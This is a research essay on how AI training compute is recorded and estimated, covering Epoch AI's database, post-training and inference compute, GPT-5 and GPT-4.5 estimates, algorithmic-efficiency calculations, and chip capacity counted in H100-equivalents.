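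Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Nearly every model on Epoch AI's list came out before August 2025, so even the Commission may have to wait until 2027 for the true figures that the seven imputed estimates replace.

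## Reasoning models and the compute that training figures leave out

Even exact training-compute figures for every model would cover only a small part of the computation behind AI. They leave out the experiments before the final training run, often the training after pretraining, and everything a model computes once people use it. These gaps mattered less while most progress came from larger pretraining runs. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models largely in other ways, and OpenAI's GPT-5 probably outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

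### What a training figure covers

DataHub, a website that hosts a March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's models database, lists the columns in each file. The file of frontier models has these places for different uses of compute:

| Use of compute | Where staff can record it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Main training-compute column |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | Separate columns |
| Generating synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes | Separate column |
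| Experiments and failed runs | No column |
| Answering users | Only the compute for one pass through the model |

The file of notable models has a column for fine-tuning compute, but none for compute used in other post-training or to generate synthetic data. Researchers who fit trends to the file therefore can't add those two amounts, even if Epoch AI's staff have estimated them.

Epoch AI's articles sometimes define training compute more widely than its database does. Its 2025 article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses the term for the whole final training run, including post-training. Two correct figures for the same model can differ just because they use different definitions.

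Synthetic data makes it even harder to decide which compute to count. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 4×10^26 FLOP and uses its output to train a small one with 4×10^25. The small model's figure is 4×10^25 FLOP under the usual rule, but 4.4×10^26 if it includes the large model's training. The second method would also count the large run again for every other model trained on its output. Epoch AI raises the question of whether to include the large run but doesn't settle it. Dario Amodei apparently considered it relevant, since he said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

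### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

According to Epoch AI, developers until recently typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Reasoning models trained this way write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

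Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If staff count only the training step, they miss at least a quarter of the compute, and more if the developer discards some attempts.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives only 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of the 15 to 35% and 5 to 20% ranges, a developer that split its chip time equally between the two would perform only a third of its operations in reinforcement learning. Even a complete count of FLOP would therefore understate how much hardware developers have moved to reinforcement learning.

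For OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch AI put the additional training at 1 to 30% of the base model's compute. Leaving that out is a small error compared with the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its best records. But post-training was growing quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. If pretraining stayed at 100 units and post-training started at 1, a year at that rate would look like this:

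| Month | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

A record that covered only pretraining would show no change while the total grew elevenfold. Epoch AI didn't expect this rate to last much more than a year, because post-training would soon use a large share of the budget.

Training figures also leave out the compute used to generate longer answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs 41 times as much. The amount of reasoning varies by model and setting, and it doesn't always rise with newer models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, GPT-5 with thinking did better than o3 while writing 50 to 80% fewer tokens.

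The compute used to run a popular model can quickly exceed the compute used to pretrain it. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so the two totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in pretraining. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion. OpenAI has around a billion users, according to Epoch AI. If the model processed 1,000 tokens a day for each of them, it would reach 45 trillion in 45 days.

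### GPT-5 and the estimates for GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February. Epoch AI argued from costs and incentives and gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5.

The argument starts from a rough estimate that the new post-training methods let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

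OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on larger models take more time and compute, and suitable training problems were scarce. Anthropic's models had also been beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

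The comparison also depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which Epoch AI raised from 6.4×10^25 to 3.8×10^26 FLOP. The earlier figure was inferred from test scores, and the later one fits estimates of the hardware and training time much better. Even with Epoch AI's low estimates for the number of chips and the length of the run, the earlier figure would mean the chips ran at only 21% utilization with 16-bit numbers. The later figure would take 100,000 H100s about 111 days at 40% utilization, and both the chip count and the duration are within the estimated ranges.

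The test scores were probably misleading because GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its size. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. When a large training run produces a disappointing model, benchmark imputation underestimates the run's size.

| | If GPT-4.5 used 6.4×10^25 | If GPT-4.5 used 3.8×10^26 |
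|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 as a multiple of GPT-4 | 3 | 18 |
| GPT-5, if it used a ninth as much | 7×10^24 FLOP | 4×10^25 FLOP |

With the lower figure, a ninefold saving would put GPT-5 at a third of GPT-4's compute, which is hard to believe. With the higher figure, the same saving would put GPT-5 close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The higher figure also leaves much more room for error, because GPT-5 could have used ten times GPT-4's compute and still have used less than GPT-4.5.

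### How developers divide their compute

GPT-5's final training run may have been smaller, but Epoch AI thinks that developing the model took more compute in total once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending gives some idea of the proportions:

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | $5 billion | $8 to 9 billion |
| of which final training runs | about $0.5 billion | no estimate |
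| Inference | $1.8 billion | $7 to 8 billion |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16 billion |

The 2024 figures come from press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that the $1 billion was one year's share of the cost. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research compute spending $2 billion and total R&D $5 billion. If it was four years, R&D came to $7 billion, and the share for final training runs falls from about 10% to 7%.

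For 2025, the table combines three Epoch AI figures: a roughly even split between R&D and inference, total spending of $16 billion from reports cited in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and an earlier projection of about $9 billion for R&D. Spending on inference therefore grew about fourfold in a year, while R&D spending grew less than twofold. These figures exclude Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models, which might add around 25% to OpenAI's total compute.

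OpenAI isn't unusual in spending so little of its R&D budget on final runs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu make the same comparison for them:

| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
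| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, though that is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes work on those models.

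The two Chinese companies' spending totals are good outside evidence because they come from the companies' own filings. The costs of the final runs are less independent, because Denain and Wu mostly took the models' training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars using an assumed utilization and price. If the database underestimates a model's compute, the estimated share of spending that went to final runs will also be too low.

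Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP, since chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run. If OpenAI's other R&D work achieved half the utilization of its final runs, those runs made up about 18% of its R&D FLOP in 2024, which is still a small minority but more than their 9.6% share of spending.

### A flat series during rapid growth

A developer's total compute can grow quickly while its largest training run stays the same size. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of each year from 2023 to 2025. The table assumes that OpenAI ran each year's chips for 12 months at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, and did one final training run of 3.8×10^26 FLOP in that time.

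| Capacity at end of | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 12 months | Share for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.10 million | 1.3×10^27 | 30% |
| 2024 | 0.39 million | 4.8×10^27 | 8% |
| 2025 | 1.74 million | 2.2×10^28 | 1.7% |

The training-compute series would be flat, but total compute would grow 17-fold, and compute for everything except the final run would grow 24-fold. One building can already hold enough chips for a run of this size. The Fairwater Atlanta site that Lee examined could complete 23 GPT-4-size runs a month, so it could repeat the GPT-4.5 run in about 24 days.

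Total compute and the size of the largest training runs used to grow at similar rates. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI notes that this roughly matches the 4 to 5× growth of training compute. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the two rates continued to match.

### Whether scaling paused

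Some observers concluded from GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 that scaling had stopped working. Transformer argued that it had only paused, because reasoning methods offered cheaper gains for a while and companies didn't have enough chips for the next step.

If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of training compute. By one estimate, such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 200,000 H100s would need almost five months. OpenAI had an estimated total of around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them for experiments and for serving users. A hundredfold increase every two years also requires compute to grow tenfold each year, much faster than even OpenAI managed.

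The other interpretation is that scaling continued but the indicator stopped measuring the input that mattered. OpenAI's R&D spending rose from $5 billion to $8 or 9 billion in the same year that its flagship model's final run apparently shrank. The best models were also no longer reliably the ones with the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5× a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period.

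The two interpretations are compatible. The evidence for a pause is convincing for pretraining at OpenAI, where chips were scarce and post-training gave better returns, but much weaker for AI compute as a whole. A forecaster who treated the smaller final run as a slowdown in all of OpenAI's inputs would have been wrong, because spending on both research and inference rose.

### The prediction for GPT-6

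In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected the easy gains from post-training to run out and new data centers to relieve the chip shortage. It also saw some risk that a lack of good training data or problems with reinforcement learning would hold training back. Josh You expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

The prediction for GPT-6 was almost certainly right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that Huang, of Nvidia, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells. Each has about 2.5 times the rated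 speed of an H100. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would exceed 3.8×10^26 FLOP in about 45 days and reach 10^27 in 117 days. If the run lasted four months, it may have reached You's milestone a year early, depending on how much of it was pretraining.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI therefore can't have used more GPUs for GPT-4.5 than Epoch AI's high estimate of 100,000.

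Larger runs still raise the problem of what to count. OpenAI credits Astra to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a figure for pretraining alone could leave out a large part of the run. Axios reports that, for the first time at OpenAI, other models also had a significant role in supervising the training. A count based on Astra's own parameters and training data would leave out the compute those models used.

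### Indicators that inherit the omission

Leaving out post-training compute most directly affects the estimated growth rate of training compute. If post-training compute grows faster than pretraining compute, the published rate will be too low. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency also use these compute figures, so they may include gains that came from unrecorded compute rather than better methods.

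Counts of large models can miss those that pass a compute threshold only because of post-training or synthetic data. The old estimate for GPT-4.5 also kept it out of one count. When Epoch AI forecast how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, it named Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data to do so. With the revised estimate for GPT-4.5, two models had passed that threshold by the end of that month.

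Training-cost estimates leave out the same work. They describe the final run correctly, but a reader who takes them for the cost of developing a model could be off by a factor of ten. The difference also matters for competition, because a company that learns from others which methods work can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that such a company could match a leading model for a fraction of the original cost.

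Estimates of a developer's total chips or power capacity don't have this gap because they include every use, but they can't separate training from other uses.

### Proposals to record compute by use

A breakdown by use would have to come from the developers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of everything it runs on its chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours and the type of work, such as research, serving customers or internal use of models. Depending on the type, the entry would also record the code, the number of tokens and whether the output later became training data. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

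In one of their invented examples, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 2% to serve customers in ways that also feed into training. The remaining 15% goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips. Measuring compute in chip-hours means the company doesn't have to account for utilization, but it still has to convert different chips to a common unit.

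Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, so its categories don't quite fit the problem here. It counts experiments, synthetic data and final training runs together as research on capabilities. The published totals would show whether that research was growing but wouldn't separate the final run from the rest, although the underlying database could. Dean and Larsen also warn that companies might misclassify work or move it to outside hardware. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. They eventually want companies to be legally liable for the reports, for instance by including them in financial disclosures.

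Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how companies divide their compute for another reason. If AI systems take over more of the research, companies will probably use more compute to run models internally, and a record of training runs wouldn't show the change. They consider the data relatively easy for companies to collect, though somebody still has to develop systems for classifying the work.

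Companies may be reluctant to share even part of this information. METR examined AI research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Globaïa's summary of METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

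## Algorithmic efficiency estimated from the same compute figures

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by measuring how much AI models have improved, subtracting the improvement they would expect from extra compute, and crediting the rest to better algorithms and data. Unrecorded compute is therefore counted as an efficiency gain. Errors in the recorded figures also distort the estimate, in ways that depend on the type of error.

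### Subtracting compute from capability

The calculation is easiest to follow in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and other researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, without using compute figures. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

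They then relate a model's capability C to its training compute F, using the natural logarithm:

C = k × log(F) + b

The slope k describes how much capability rises with compute. The term b describes efficiency, since a model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same capability. From one year to the next, the changes are:

ΔC = k × Δlog(F) + Δb

Dividing by k and rearranging gives the growth in efficiency:

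Δb / k = ΔC / k − Δlog(F)

Efficiency growth is therefore capability growth divided by k, minus compute growth. These terms are logarithms, so e raised to the result is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year.

To find k, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, because models in a family share algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. At the frontier, capability rose by 0.55 units a year and b by 0.297. These figures give an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

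Without better algorithms, the same improvement would have required about 26× more compute each year (e^(0.55/0.168)). Dividing 26 by the efficiency gain gives compute growth of about 4.5× a year, close to the rates Epoch AI publishes.

### Overstated compute growth

If the records overstate compute growth, less of the improvement is left to credit to algorithms. The two errors are equal in logarithms and have opposite signs. The table applies this to the 4× to 6× interval that Epoch AI gives for compute growth, with k and capability growth unchanged:

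| Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Total | Capability growth if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6.6× | 26× | 0.32 units a year |
| 5× | 5.3× | 26× | 0.28 |
| 6× | 4.4× | 26× | 0.25 |

A forecaster who assumes both trends will continue gets the right total even if the split between them is wrong. The split matters in forecasts where compute growth slows or a law limits it, and when the two rates come from different sources. If compute actually grew 4× a year but the efficiency estimate was based on 5×, a forecaster who combined that estimate with the true 4× would get a total of 21×.

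An error that multiplies every compute figure by the same amount doesn't change the estimated rate of efficiency progress, because it shifts every model's b equally. An error in one record can matter a lot when there are few models. If GPT-4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, its b would be 0.12 units higher, which is about five months of efficiency progress at the published rate. Grok 4's figure could be off by a factor of 31, which would shift its b by almost two years of progress.

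### Random errors and the slope

Random errors in recorded compute largely average out of a growth rate, but not out of k. On a plot of capability against compute, these errors spread the models out horizontally but not vertically, so the fitted line is too flat. As with the link between compute and time horizons that Costa wanted to study, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by λ, the share of the variance in recorded log compute that comes from real differences between models.

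Suppose the models' true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The errors in "Likely" records have a standard deviation of 1/1.645, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. Then λ is 1/(1 + 0.61²), and k falls to 73% of its true value. Because capability growth is divided by k, the efficiency estimate rises. With a true gain of 6× a year, the results would be:

| Confidence label of all records | Share of the true slope | Estimated efficiency gain per year |
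|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 6× |
| Confident | 92% | 8× |
| Likely | 73% | 20× |
| Speculative | 55% | 86× |

These errors inflate both the total and the efficiency gain, so they don't cancel out. If the models' true compute varied less, the slope would shrink further.

The main estimate of 6× mostly avoids this problem because Meta published the size and training data of its Llama models. But each family has only four models, and k ranges from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2, which correspond to efficiency gains of 20× and 4× a year. The intervals for the three families together run from 1× to 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

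Other methods use all the models with compute estimates. Fitting capability to compute alone gives a k of 0.22 and an efficiency gain of only 2.7× to 3.5× a year. This k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so k includes some of the effect of better algorithms.

Including the release date in the same regression gave a gain of 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. This implies a k of about 0.12, roughly three quarters of the family average. "Likely" errors would produce a drop of almost exactly this size. The match could easily be a coincidence, though, because compute and release date rise together and a regression can't separate their effects well.

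### Circular estimates

Epoch AI's staff imputed some compute figures from test scores, so using those figures to measure algorithmic efficiency is circular. Suppose two models each used 10^25 FLOP, but the newer one has algorithms that are six times as efficient. Its scores would match those of a model with the older algorithms trained on 6×10^25 FLOP, so staff would record that figure for the newer model. An analyst would then find that compute had grown sixfold and efficiency hadn't improved.

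Imputing a model's compute gives it the same b in the formula as the models that staff used to fit the curve, which hides unusually bad algorithms as well as unusually good ones. GPT-4.5's imputed compute was only a sixth of the later estimate, so the model looked six times as efficient as it does now.

Epoch AI tells users to exclude imputed figures from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, which they can do using the database's estimation-method field. This is the right advice, but following it removes important models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaving analysts to measure progress at the frontier from a few closed models and many open ones.

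### Published estimates

The estimate that later work usually starts from is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on predicting text from Wikipedia and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a scaling law for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

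L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" assumes that better algorithms make a model behave as if its parameter count and training data were larger, by a factor that grows exponentially over time. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is a gain of 2.7× a year.

Most of the parameter counts (N) and dataset sizes (D) came directly from about 200 papers, and the researchers calculated compute as 6 × N × D. The study therefore uses the same counting rule as Epoch AI's database, but depends less on the database's estimates for closed models. It still uses the database's growth trend to compare gains from algorithms with growth in compute. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, the researchers put the gain from algorithms at 22,000× and the growth in compute at about a millionfold. They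 warn that no gain in their data reached even 10,000×.

This estimate could also be too high if its slope, β, is too flat. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that the study puts β at about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The rate of progress in using data is the effect of time divided by β, so it could be nine times too high. If the overall exponential growth rate were also nine times too high, the gain would be 1.1× a year instead of 2.7×.

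Whitfill's explanation is that developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A company with better algorithms may need less data to compete, which makes data look less useful than it is. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when developers with better algorithms used smaller datasets, and as 16.5% when they used larger ones. Whitfill calls the factor of nine preliminary, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the low β to the scale of the models in their data. But the gap between 0.04 and 0.37 is large enough that their interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months probably understates the uncertainty.

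The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. It measures how quickly developers match an existing capability with less compute, using Epoch AI's compute figures and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each index score, the author, Aaron Scher, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16× a year on the median line and 57× a year on a weighted average.

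Individual lines ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, according to the LessWrong version of the study. The steepest line covers less than seven months and starts at the release date of Grok 3, whose compute figure Epoch AI rates "Likely". If the six models on that line were evenly spaced, a threefold error in Grok 3's figure alone would change the yearly rate about fourfold. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average to 44× but didn't change the median, so the median is more trustworthy.

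For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained their own small models. Their results imply that algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023.

| Study | Gain per year | Interval | Source of compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) | Parameters and data reported in papers |
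| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× (95%, across families) | Epoch AI's database |
| MIRI | 16× or 57× | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× | Epoch AI's database |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | none for the yearly rate | Own training runs, plus Epoch AI's growth trend |

Anson Ho, who co-wrote both studies listed under Ho, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, improves 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho doubts it is a coincidence that several methods all find rapid progress. But two of the higher estimates use the same compute records, so they would probably agree somewhat even if those records were wrong.

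Most evidence from outside the database suggests slower efficiency gains. In an experiment described by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. A statistical study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu found a faster gain of 2.5× a year, although it used different models and methods.

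*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two more estimates of algorithmic progress in language models. One is about 3× a year, based on the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The other is a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Neither appears to start from Epoch AI's training-compute figures, but prices can fall for many reasons besides better algorithms, and Amodei didn't explain his guess in the passage cited.

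### Gains that grow with scale

The statistical estimates generally assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They removed individual innovations from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains since the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, multiply to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×.

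They then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives the following gains:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352× |
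| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of 3,360× with the earlier estimate of 22,000× and find a remaining gap of 6.5×. But the earlier estimate covers nine years and theirs covers eleven, so the yearly rates, 3.0× for the earlier estimate and 2.1× for theirs, are further apart than the totals suggest.

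These researchers ran their own experiments, but their yearly rate still depends on Epoch AI. To match compute levels to dates, they assume that compute grew 4.1× a year, which is Epoch AI's trend for notable models. If that trend is too high, their estimate of efficiency growth is also too high, because efficiency in their estimate depends on scale. The same error makes efficiency growth too low when researchers subtract compute growth from capability growth.

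In one example, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year when compute grows 4.1× a year. If compute had grown only 3× a year, the same relationship would give 46%.

The choice of comparison algorithm matters more than the growth trend. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts model is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. The same series of models shows no efficiency growth when measured against that Transformer. A published growth rate therefore means little unless readers know which older algorithm it is measured against.

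### How strong the evidence for scale dependence is

The gap between the two designs clearly widens within the experiments, but the size of the gain in large models is much less certain. Epoch AI notes in its review that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better training settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

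*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that Gundlach and colleagues' paper may understate the effect. It cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2×.

Forethought also uses an earlier version of the paper's results to estimate progress without growing compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× along the historical compute trend, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155×, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers.

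Better data is the main alternative explanation for the high measured rates. Ho argues in a review that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. But most of the leading models of that period have no compute figure, which weakens this argument.

The review's better argument for the importance of data is based on distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. By the usual accounting, this is an efficiency gain of more than 30×, but counting the original model's training too would bring the total to 103%, leaving no gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, and including those models lowered the estimated gain only slightly, from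 about 6× to 5×. Developers often don't say whether they used distillation, so the main analysis may have included some distilled models anyway.

Another disagreement is whether finding good algorithms requires large experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, distinguishes advances that depend on compute from those that don't, and argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that developers first built the article's three largest advances at tiny scale. Both could be right, since an idea can work in a small model but show its full value only in a large one.

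### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

The debate matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without much new hardware. In many models of this scenario, the outcome depends on a ratio called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Existing estimates of r are on both sides of 1. If past efficiency gains depended partly on growing training runs, those estimates are too high for a period when compute stays constant.

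Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this bias exists but thinks it is small. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare new algorithms with recent ones, not decade-old ones. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×.

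To remove the bias, the company would use the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with only 10^25 FLOP. In the example, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. Compute grew only threefold between the two original models, so the increase in scale added little bias.

The reply is persuasive about comparisons over a single year, and it fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the measured rate depends on the baseline. It is less persuasive about public estimates that cover a decade. Even in Davidson's example, the correction lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which changes the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

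Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithms useful, so researchers who start with much more compute could find improvements that earlier researchers couldn't have noticed. There is little direct evidence for this, because it concerns algorithms that nobody has found yet.

Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to measure the bias. The most useful number would be how well each year's algorithms perform with the previous year's compute. Companies know how much compute they used, so the result wouldn't depend on Epoch AI's estimates. The comparison would need only one extra training run at a scale they had already reached.

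## Chip capacity counted in H100-equivalents

Estimates of chip capacity are based on sales and company disclosures instead of records of individual models, so they offer a partial check on estimates of training compute growth. Counting chips by rated speed, in H100-equivalents, works fairly well for training but greatly understates how much newer chips have improved at running AI agents.

### From revenue to chips

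Epoch AI estimates the number of AMD chips the same way it does for Nvidia, by dividing revenue by estimated prices. Its staff are least confident in their estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips. Large data centers that use Trainium provide a minimum count, but the central estimate relies on indirect evidence.

Epoch AI reports in its changelog that a bug made the Nvidia model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than staff intended, so it underestimated the number of chips. A price that is 10% too high would lower the chip count by 9%. If the error started in 2024, true growth of 2.5× that year would look like 2.3×.

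Epoch AI checks its chip counts against the supply chain. It calculates how many wafers and how much high-speed memory the estimated chips would need, then compares the results with supply, which it estimates from the wafer revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC and from memory makers' disclosures. If the chips needed more memory than the suppliers had made, the chip counts would be too high.

The number of chips sold is also larger than the number in use. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay barely affects the growth rate when growth is steady, but a shrinking delay makes running capacity grow faster than sales.

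For individual companies, the best evidence of computing capacity is often data on electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, so power roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster, by about 4× a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The power figures come from OpenAI, but the additional growth in Epoch AI's estimate depends on chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI used.

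The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents.

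### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × chip's 8-bit speed / H100's 8-bit speed

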